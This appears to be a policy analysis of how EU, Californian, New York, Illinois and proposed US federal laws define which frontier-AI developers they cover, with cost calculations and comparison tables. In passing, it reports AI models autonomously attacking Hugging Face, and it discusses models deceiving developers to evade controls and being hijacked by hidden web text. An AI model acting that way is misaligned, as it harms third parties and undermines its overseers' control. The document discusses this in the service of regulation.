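The DSA's threshold is easier to maintain than a compute threshold because the EU's population changes slowly. But user numbers measure reach rather than capability. Safe Superintelligence has no users, and Claude Mythos Preview was at first available only to selected partners, so neither would have met the DSA's threshold.

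Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) examined reach for the Commission's research centre in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*. Annex XIII already includes reach as one of several criteria. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface would use the DSA for risks from ChatGPT's design and use, and the AI Act for how OpenAI builds the model, according to Uuk's October summary of her analysis. Different teams at the Commission enforce the two laws, and she recommends that they connect their risk assessments.

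## State laws that combine compute and revenue

California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier developers with the same two thresholds. A company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations has some duties, and if it also has more than $500 million in annual revenue, it has many more. The EU's AI Act uses revenue only to set the maximum fine, whereas in the three states revenue also determines how much a developer must disclose about the dangers of its models. The revenue threshold spares start-ups much of the compliance work, but it also spares well-funded laboratories that have no products to sell.

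### SB 1047 and its veto

California's first attempt, SB 1047, had no revenue threshold. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and it ended up covering models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and other critical harms, and to remain able to shut the models down. From 2026, developers would also have needed a yearly independent audit, and the attorney general could have demanded the unredacted report, according to Legiplex, a bill-tracking site.

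The compute and cost tests nearly coincided in 2024. The chips DeepSeek used perform about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of full speed and $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations would cost

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15 × 3,600) × $2 ≈ $139 million.

If chips performed twice as much computation per dollar, the cost would fall to about $69 million, and the bill would not have covered an identical model. As prices fell, the bill would have exempted dangerous models as well as ordinary ones.

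The bill also assigned responsibility for modified models. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become responsible for the result. Otherwise, the original developer would have stayed responsible. Someone would always have been answerable for a modified model, but a developer of open-weight models would have been answerable for changes made by people it could not control.

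The bill would have allowed a state agency to change the compute figures from 2027, but not to replace compute with another measure. Critics feared that the bill would become obsolete, covering routine development while missing smaller models that efficient training had made capable, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank.

Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

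Newsom was right that the compute threshold could miss capable smaller models. The small o1-mini had taken first place on the Capabilities Index less than three weeks before his veto, and DeepSeek released R1 less than four months after it. But this was a reason to cover some smaller models as well, and the veto left the large ones unregulated too. A year later he signed a law with the same compute threshold.

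### The expert report of June 2025

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of thresholds.

| What the threshold measures | Example | When a developer knows the answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Before training | Indicates little about the model |
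| Cost | Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Only loosely related to risk |
| The model | Results of safety tests | After at least some training | Tests are immature and hard to compare |
| Impact | Number of users | After release | Comes too late to prevent early harm |

They considered compute the most attractive measure of cost, but advised lawmakers to combine it with other measures for most purposes. They were sceptical of using general company characteristics such as headcount, because a small new company can build a powerful model. They also recommended a way to replace both the metric and its value when technology changes.

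The report gives eight examples of frontier models from March 2025, and at least three of them used far fewer than 10^26 operations. DeepSeek's R1 used about 3.5 × 10^24. By the usual formula, Alibaba's QwQ-32B used about the same amount and Meta's Llama 3.3 about 6 × 10^24. A law with a 10^26 threshold would not have covered several models that the state's advisers called "frontier".

### The two tiers of SB 53

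Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) calls it "a very light-touch approach". The law mostly requires developers to explain what they do about catastrophic risks, and the state doesn't set the safety standards. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

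| Duty or penalty | Any developer above 10^26 | Developer also above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each released model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
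| Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

A developer enters the lower tier when it begins training a model that it intends to take above 10^26 operations. This is early enough to cover a new company before it can release anything dangerous. But the developer doesn't have to disclose the basic facts in the first row, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, until it makes the model available to others.

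Suppose Safe Superintelligence trained such a model and used it only for its own research. It would have to protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents, but it would not have to publish anything about the model or tell the state about risks from internal use, even though the model would have no other use. SB 53's civil penalties would not apply to it either.

### What legislators removed

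In July 2025, the committee added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53 to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, according to the California Assembly. By September the threshold was $500 million. Legislators also responded to opponents by narrowing the law for every developer. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and made some types of incident reportable only if they caused actual harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that SB 1047's shutdown requirement had already been dropped. Critics had called it technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development.

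An earlier version let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Removing that power was the most important change for a moving frontier. The final law instead has the Department of Technology review the definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature, with the first report due by 1 January 2027.

The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how complicated the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. It must also look at federal and international thresholds and consult academics, companies and the open-source community. These criteria are sensible, but they favour compute thresholds over capability tests, which can't be run until there is a model to test.

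The review can't change the law by itself. If the legislature acted on the first report during its 2027 session, the new definition would ordinarily take effect in January 2028. The European Commission's procedure for amending its threshold takes three to six months. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* supports the law's limited scope but says its value depends on whether California keeps updating its definition of "frontier".

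Leaving the decision to legislators is reasonable because the attorney general enforces the law, so the original arrangement would have let one elected official choose whom to regulate and then sue them. A compromise would be to let an agency change the compute figure within statutory limits and give the legislature a right to object.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, as well as models distilled from them if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). Illinois then enacted SB 315 with the same thresholds.

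The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the three laws' duties, and AI Law Tracker gives 1 January 2027 as the start date for New York's law.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower tier | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Upper tier | Also more than $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Upper tier | Upper tier | Upper tier |
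| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audits | No | No | Yearly, upper tier |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Dates | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Enacted in summer 2026 |

When New York copied California's law, it dropped its cost test and its distillation clause. Dropping the cost test was an improvement, because a model above 10^26 operations now stays covered however cheap computing becomes. But without the distillation clause, a developer can transfer much of a covered model's ability to a smaller model without taking on any duties for the smaller one. The clause would have been hard to enforce, since officials would have had to prove whose outputs a developer had used, but it was a rare attempt in state law to deal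 with cheaper ways of building capable models.

New York and Illinois, unlike California, also require large developers to keep the state informed of who owns them. If a leading developer were sold or broken up, officials in New York and Illinois should at least know whom to ask about its models.

In *Regulating the Frontier*, a comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, Bailey (2026) considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument for letting companies write their own safety frameworks, which they can revise when they find a new danger. But it doesn't justify the thresholds, which are as fixed as any detailed rule.

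Other states may adopt the same approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Matching laws cost companies less to follow, but they have the same gaps. An American start-up that built a model like R1 would fall below the compute threshold in all three states, so a second or third state law would add no protection.

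The laws also let developers meet some state duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. Congress could still override the state laws altogether.

### The first year of SB 53

Large developers must post their frameworks online. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks go confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public-records law. The office's first public summary of incidents, without company names, is due in January 2027. Until then, outsiders have no official count of the reports it has received.

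*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design their own precautions and disclose them, and government bodies check what they say. The checking is the weaker part, because, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had warned, the law gave the state no systematic way to verify compliance and left it dependent on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

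The most serious failure came when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was above both the compute and revenue thresholds, so the law covered the company. But the state said the attack did not meet the threshold for a report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The definition of a critical safety incident helps explain this. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls can count without any injury, but only if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A break-in at another company that hurts nobody can easily fall outside all of these categories.

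SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of an incident that increased the risk of critical harm, such as a model acting on its own initiative, even if no harm followed. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the original bill. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable in Europe, although similar incidents may not be.

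California had to get the details by other means. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In November he sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the attack (LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026). A subpoena can produce far more detail than an incident report, but only after officials have heard about the incident, and they heard about this one because OpenAI disclosed it.

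In August, OpenAI asked California to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training and testing. The company had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the suspicion that expensive new duties would also hold back smaller rivals. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays". The proposal may be correct even if it is self-interested, since the Hugging Face attack happened before any release.

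On 18 November the state published recommendations that would restore much of what legislators had removed. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) calls for compulsory independent testing, wider incident reporting, and power to order a shutdown in an emergency. It also proposes baseline standards for "all AI companies". Taken literally, these would apply regardless of the compute and revenue thresholds, and the legislature would have to decide what to require of a five-person company with a harmless chatbot.

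### For and against a revenue test

The fullest argument for using revenue comes from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and so has an obvious interest in the matter. *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) points out that training costs are hard to assign because companies increasingly build on one another's models. For one of the small Llama-based models that DeepSeek made by distillation, it estimates that the final training run cost under $1,000, while all the research by DeepSeek and Meta that contributed to the model cost closer to $1 billion. A regulator's figure for the training cost could therefore vary by a factor of a million, depending on what it counted.

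Revenue is much easier to measure than compute, because companies already keep audited accounts. Appenzeller and Perault also argue that a company with high revenue can afford lawyers and compliance staff. They concede that a revenue threshold set too low would still burden young companies with high costs.

Their argument is about which companies can afford to comply with regulation, but revenue is an unreliable measure even of that. Safe Superintelligence has raised $7 billion and could easily pay someone to write a safety framework. Any company that trains a model with 10^26 operations must spend about $139 million on computing at the prices used above, so the compute threshold already excludes companies that are small in any ordinary sense. At present, the revenue test therefore mainly exempts well-funded laboratories with few customers.

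A revenue test could eventually protect companies that really are small, because training above the compute threshold may become cheaper and more common. If the price of computing fell by 90%, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $14 million. Epoch AI expects more than 200 models above that threshold by 2030. The test makes more sense as a safeguard in case the compute threshold becomes outdated than as a way to identify today's leading developers.

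Revenue also lags capability. OpenAI had about $30 million in revenue in 2022, so under SB 53's revenue test it would not have been a "large" developer when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. It would have become one in January 2024, after leading the index for more than nine months. Anthropic took first place twice in the first half of 2024, although its revenue for 2023 was below $100 million. Revenue alone would have kept both companies out of the upper tier while they led, though their models were also too small for the compute threshold.

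Today's three leading developers each have revenue far above $500 million, so their duties would stay the same if their ranking changed. The next table shows how the thresholds apply to other kinds of developer.

| Developer | Above 10^26? | Above $500 million? | Position under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI after Grok 3 | Yes | Yes, with affiliates | Upper tier |
| Safe Superintelligence, if it trained a 10^26 model | Yes | No | Lower tier |
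| A large software company with a model like R1 | No | Yes | Not covered |
| A start-up with a model like R1 | No | No | Not covered |

xAI had little revenue of its own when it released Grok 3 in February 2025. But SB 53 counts companies under common control, and Elon Musk also controlled the social network X, which earned over $2 billion a year. An ordinary investor's revenue doesn't count. Nvidia's stake in Safe Superintelligence would move the laboratory into the upper tier only if it gave Nvidia control.

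The definition doesn't depend on a developer's nationality, so it could cover a Chinese company too. But even DeepSeek's V4-Pro is well below the compute threshold, and California would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the United States.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* mentions a concern that companies might stay just below 10^26 operations or arrange their businesses to avoid the revenue threshold. In California, few companies seem likely to turn away customers to avoid publishing a safety framework, and counting affiliates makes it harder to get under the revenue threshold by splitting up a business. Companies have a stronger incentive to stay under the same threshold in Illinois, where crossing it brings a compulsory audit.

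A test that accepts other signs of size would cover the laboratories that revenue misses. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, requires a company to meet at least two of four conditions:

- a valuation above $10 billion, with AI as a substantial part of the business
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development
- more than $500 million a year in spending on AI research and development
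- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products

Safe Superintelligence would qualify on its valuation and the money it has raised, even without selling anything. A start-up that copied DeepSeek's methods on a small budget would still meet none of the four criteria.

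## Coverage by research spending: the Carnegie proposal and the FRONTIER Act

A research spending test can identify a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing, which SB 53's revenue test can't do. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed research spending as the main trigger for frontier regulation in their July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. The FRONTIER Act, a bill put before Congress a year later, includes spending thresholds but applies them only to companies that also meet compute and revenue thresholds. A laboratory without sales therefore stays in the lowest tier, and a developer whose method uses too little compute to meet the threshold isn't in any tier.

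### Why companies rather than models

Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a law with a compute trigger has to settle many awkward questions about what to count:

- Reasoning models learn partly from text that other models generate. Does the compute used to generate that text count?
- If a training run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, does the repeated work count twice?
- If a model keeps learning after its release, does all the compute its customers use count as training?
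- If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses it to train a new model below the threshold, should the law cover the new model too?

Legislators could answer each question, but different states might choose different answers, so two laws with the same threshold could cover different models. The EU and US definitions already differ on the first question, since the EU counts generating synthetic data, while the FRONTIER Act's definition lists the original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications, but not synthetic data. Companies would also have reason to prefer whichever count kept them below the threshold. Regulators would then have to audit training runs, at a cost to both sides, without making any model safer.

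Several models can also be dangerous in combination. For example, a developer might have a highly capable autonomous agent that has no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has some. Each may be fairly safe alone, but the agent could use the weaker model's information. A developer could also run hundreds of small models, each far below the threshold, in parallel on one task.

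A trigger could instead refer directly to dangerous properties, such as a tendency to deceive. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that these properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and that experts disagree about how to measure them. A company that discovered its model was dangerous would also take on new duties, which would discourage it from looking. Outside testing would weaken that incentive, although outsiders need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model.

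Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer the way American law treats banks and insurers to the way it treats drugs. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because once a pill leaves the factory, its maker doesn't normally do anything that makes it riskier. But a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. They think a widely used AI system is more like the bank's product. Users find ways around its safeguards, text hidden on websites can hijack it, and someone may have tampered with its training data, so its safety depends on what the developer keeps doing.

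The comparison works well for a model that customers use through the developer's own servers, but less well for an open-weight model, which the developer can no longer monitor or repair once people have downloaded it.

Their other main claim is that the companies at the frontier, and the amounts they spend, change more slowly than the models. The Capabilities Index supports the part about companies, since in nearly half the changes of top model, one OpenAI model replaced another. But the companies just behind the leader changed much more often, and a rule about large developers has to cover them too.

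### A threshold of $1 billion a year

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statutory wording covers any person or organisation that spent more than $1 billion on relevant AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Relevant research means work on broadly trained models that aims, expressly or foreseeably, at abilities comparable to or beyond typical human cognition. They present the wording as an illustration, and legislators could change the amount, count only spending on compute, or combine several tests.

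The words "plans to spend" make this a good trigger for new entrants. Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $7 billion, would come under the rule in any year it planned to spend more than $1 billion, even if it had no customers, product or finished model.

A high spending threshold also exempts small companies and lets a regulator with few experts concentrate on the largest developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems. They think the main purpose of regulation, at least for now, is to help the public and officials learn how serious the risks are. The biggest spenders are a sensible place to look for that information.

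Spending is also hard to measure. A company can easily revise its spending plans or keep them private, and its published accounts rarely separate research on general-purpose models from other work on AI. The sample wording also depends partly on the aim of the research, so a developer could describe its project as a narrow business tool to avoid coverage. Amazon and Microsoft would probably qualify on their budgets, although neither has a model near the top of the index. Covering them is reasonable if the duty is to disclose information, since both could return to the frontier, but it is harder to justify if the duty is to undergo expensive audits.

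A company might also split its research among subsidiaries that each spend $900 million a year. The Carnegie proposal addresses this by treating closely related entities as a group. This covers common ownership but not every form of cooperation. For example, Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and licensed its models, which gave it much of what a buyer would want without buying the company.

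The more serious problem is that dangerous capability may spread to developers behind the frontier, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no good answer. Nine other companies matched GPT-5 within about a year of its release, including Thinking Machines and Moonshot, whose budgets are far smaller than Google's. Lowering the threshold to $100 million would cover more such companies, but also many that pose little danger, and the methods might keep getting cheaper. A spending trigger is therefore much better for watching the most advanced developers for unknown risks than for containing a particular capability.

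### Adding compute to the test

The Institute for Law and AI prefers to keep training compute in the definition and combine it with other tests. Which companies a law covers then depends on how it combines them. For example, one company might spend $2 billion a year on research but use 5 × 10^25 operations to train its largest model, while a smaller company spends $400 million and trains a model with 2 × 10^26. A law that applies above either 10^26 operations or $1 billion a year would cover both companies, but a law that requires a company to exceed both thresholds would cover neither.

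Neither version covers a start-up that uses DeepSeek's methods on a small budget. Cheaper methods reduce both compute and spending, so a spending test misses much the same developers as a compute test. To cover this start-up, the law would need to test something other than the start-up's inputs, such as what its model can do.

A compute test does help with a different weakness of a spending test, which may cover a bank or carmaker that spends over $1 billion on AI to detect fraud or steer cars. The compute test excludes such a company without any dispute over the aim of its research.

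### From the June draft to the July bill

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Its part on frontier AI had sections on transparency, independent verification, whistleblowers and state laws (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft*, 2026, table of contents). The draft also covered workforce training, cybersecurity and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

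The draft set a revenue threshold of $50 million, a tenth of SB 53's, but any revenue threshold would exclude a laboratory with no sales, regardless of what models it had trained.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party. They had developed it as part of the larger package, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The House referred it to two committees the same day, and it was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Other members of Congress have offered alternatives, including the MONITOR bill and the SAFE AI bill, which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced in November.

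The July bill has three tiers. The lowest has no revenue test, which corrects the draft's omission. The figures below come from the bill as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives. Each higher tier also requires everything in the first row.

| Tier | Test | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | None |
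| Large | Over 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | $17 million in revenue, $333 million in spending |
| Very large | Over 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | $1.7 billion in revenue, $3.3 billion in spending |

On an annual basis, the spending threshold for a large developer is a third of the Carnegie figure, and the threshold for a very large developer is more than three times the Carnegie figure. AI spending includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, whether a company treats the money as a current expense or a long-term investment. Companies therefore can't reduce the total by choosing a different accounting method.

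The bill tests each developer on the first day of every month, so it can cover a new one much sooner than SB 53, which uses the preceding calendar year. Suppose a laboratory has already spent $1 billion, then starts selling in January and earns $80 million a month. It becomes a large developer on 1 February and has to publish a safety framework by early May, assuming the law has been in force for at least a year.

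The revenue requirement in the upper tiers is still a mistake. A company that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford an auditor even if it has earned nothing, so the requirement mainly exempts laboratories that have chosen not to sell products. Congress could remove it and keep every other threshold.

### Duties in each tier

| Duty | Frontier developer | Large | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the time of release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
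| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | No | Yes | Yes |
| Register with the Commerce Department and disclose major owners | No | Yes | Yes |
| Send summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hire a licensed verifier | No | No | Yes |

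A developer that breaks these rules would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. Unlike under SB 53, the penalty also applies in the lowest tier. The penalty for failing to register is $10,000 a day.

The release report must include any risk assessments made under the developer's safety framework. A developer in the lowest tier doesn't need a framework, so its report could be little more than a release date, a list of languages and a description of intended uses. If it lets selected partners use a model confidentially for security reasons, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, it may delay publication but must give the report to the Commerce Department by the time the partners get the model.

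The FRONTIER Act has stronger incident reporting rules than California's SB 53. Unlike under SB 53, loss of control over a model qualifies as an incident even if nobody is injured, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would very probably qualify. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

The bill defines its upper tiers by properties of the company, but most of its duties concern models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 is above this threshold, which would make OpenAI a frontier developer, but its tentative estimate for GPT-5 is below it. If the GPT-5 estimate is right, OpenAI would not have to publish a release report on GPT-5 or cover it in its framework, even though GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the Capabilities Index. Ball and Ramakrishnan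 wanted both the trigger and the duties to cover the developer's activities as a whole. The bill could come closer to this by requiring a large developer's framework to cover all its general-purpose models.

### Licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by government to assess developers' safety measures. The Act would create a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to issue the licences.

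The verifier assesses whether a developer's safety framework, governance and precautions are good enough, whereas the annual auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own framework. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass the audit by following it. The verifier must cover internal use as well as released models and report at least every six months. The report goes to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes before officials see it.

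To get a licence, an organisation must submit a plan that describes its tests, its staff's qualifications, how it will make developers correct problems, and how it will keep its methods up to date. The under secretary must find that the plan is adequate and that the organisation is independent of the AI industry. A verifier can lose its licence for reasons that include having a misleading plan, losing its independence, or having methods that technical changes have made obsolete. It can also lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it shows that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

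This arrangement suits a changing frontier better than detailed statutory rules. A verifier can change its tests when developers adopt a new training method, and the government can withdraw its licence if it doesn't. Verifiers could also apply their experience with one developer to another, so if an unfamiliar company took the lead, it would still have an experienced regulator.

However, very large developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. If several verifiers were licensed, a developer would have a reason to choose the most lenient. The threat of losing a licence helps counter this, but a weak verifier might keep its licence for years if nothing went visibly wrong. The bill would require conflict-of-interest rules. It would also require the Comptroller General, who heads the government's audit office, to report to Congress each year on the market for verifiers.

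The standard that verifiers apply is also very broad. Safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. Suppose a developer expects a model to produce $100 billion in benefits, and the model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. A verifier that simply multiplied would put the expected damage at

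0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion,

which is a tenth of the benefit, so the model would pass. Many people would reject a 1% chance of such a disaster, particularly if the developer received most of the benefit and the public bore most of the risk. The under secretary could set stricter minimum requirements for assessments, but the bill itself doesn't specify a maximum probability of catastrophe.

Verification would also start slowly. The under secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules. Developers would not have to hire a verifier until at least a year after the first verifier able to take on a client is licensed. If the rules took the full 180 days and a licence followed immediately, the first developers would have to hire verifiers about 18 months after the bill became law. If nobody qualified for a licence, the duty would never begin.

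### Emergency orders

The bill doesn't require approval before a release, but it would let the Secretary of Commerce stop the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage are the same as SB 53's. The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan describes two kinds of order:

1. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too immediate.
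2. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days. The secretary can renew it only with a fresh finding.

The developer can ask for a fast hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to a federal court in Washington. Breaking an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation is a crime.

These orders apply to all three tiers, so the secretary could stop a laboratory that had never sold anything, but might not learn of the danger in time. A verifier that discovers an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the secretary within 72 hours, but only very large developers have verifiers. For the lowest tier, the government would rely mostly on confidential reports from the public and incident reports from the developer, which could be close to an accident for months without having an incident to report.

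No order could apply to a model below 10^26 operations. Above that threshold, an order would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This exclusivity protects developers from improvised bans by other agencies, but it also leaves no other federal power to restrict a model on those grounds if the procedure fails.

### Thresholds that can only rise

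The under secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. The bill requires a review at least every two years, and an increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final regulation was published. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, it would increase 25-fold between reviews two years apart.

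Raising dollar thresholds makes sense because inflation alone pushes more companies over a fixed amount. Upward changes also let the government release ordinary developers from their duties as computing gets cheaper. If an official could lower the thresholds freely, a single regulation might bring in thousands of small companies that Congress never meant to cover.

But the bill also tells the under secretary to consider advances in algorithms, which can justify a lower compute threshold because they let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If a start-up matched the best models with 10^25 operations, the evidence would support lowering the threshold, but the under secretary would have no power to do so. On a plain reading, the under secretary couldn't even reverse a mistaken increase. A fixed minimum of, say, 10^25 operations would prevent the worst overreach and still allow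 some reductions.

State legislatures might not be able to fill the gap either. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The narrower July bill bars states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors, set rules for their own purchases and enforce general laws such as those on fraud.

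Although the clause refers to "new" obligations, Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. The office also mentions no expiry date for the July version, so the narrower override may last longer than the one in the draft would have. If courts also applied the clause to smaller models, California could not require a safety framework from a start-up with a model like R1, and only Congress could extend these duties to that company.

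Timing creates another gap, because large developers would have at least a year after enactment before they needed a framework or an audit. If the override took effect immediately, Illinois's compulsory audits could stop before the federal ones began. Capitol Releases quotes a supporter who called the bill "undoubtedly a step in the right direction" but wanted state laws to remain until their federal replacements were ready. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also judged the bill better than the draft and asked for further changes.

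### Five hypothetical developers

The next table applies the Carnegie trigger and the July bill to five imaginary companies. Revenue and spending are totals for 36 months, and the Carnegie column assumes that each company spends the same amount every year.

| Developer | Largest model | Revenue | AI spending | Carnegie trigger | FRONTIER Act tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established leader | 5 × 10^26 | $40 billion | $60 billion | Covered | Very large |
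| Laboratory without revenue | 3 × 10^26 | None | $6 billion | Covered | Lowest |
| Cheap new entrant | 4 × 10^24 | $20 million | $100 million | Not covered | None |
| Foreign open-weight developer | 2 × 10^26 | $600 million | $3.9 billion | Covered | Large, if US law applies |
| Company fine-tuning another's model | 3 × 10^26, plus 10^25 of its own | $8 billion | $4.5 billion | Covered | Large or none |

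The established leader has every duty, and nothing changes if a competitor of similar size overtakes it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would very probably all have every duty, so no new decision would be needed if one overtook another.

The laboratory without revenue could spend its $6 billion, train the best model in the world and use it only for its own research. It would have to report incidents and obey emergency orders, but it wouldn't have to publish anything or hire an auditor. A $51 million contract would make it a large developer on the first day of the following month, whereas the Carnegie trigger would have covered it from the start.

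Neither approach covers the low-cost new entrant. Its compute is 4% of the threshold and its spending is a tenth of what the large tier requires, so modestly lowering either figure wouldn't bring it in. Even with $10 billion in revenue, it would fall outside the bill because it would still lack a model above 10^26 operations.

On paper, the foreign developer would count as large under the bill, which covers entities operating in "interstate or foreign commerce". That could include a company that offers its model to Americans. But collecting a fine from a company with no American assets would be difficult, and an emergency order could not retrieve copies of the weights. A more efficient foreign developer that stayed below the compute threshold would fall outside the bill altogether. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's V4-Pro used less than a tenth of that compute.

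Whether the law covers a company that fine-tunes someone else's model depends on how a court reads the definition. A frontier model's compute includes the original run and any fine-tuning that "the developer" applies to an earlier model. If the original run counts even when another company did it, the total is 3.1 × 10^26 and the company is a large developer. A five-person firm that slightly adjusted the same model would also be a frontier developer, though only in the lowest tier. If only the company's own compute counts, its total is 10^25 and it has no duties. The EU's guidelines avoid this uncertainty by normally covering a company that modifies a model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute, which would be 10^26 operations here.

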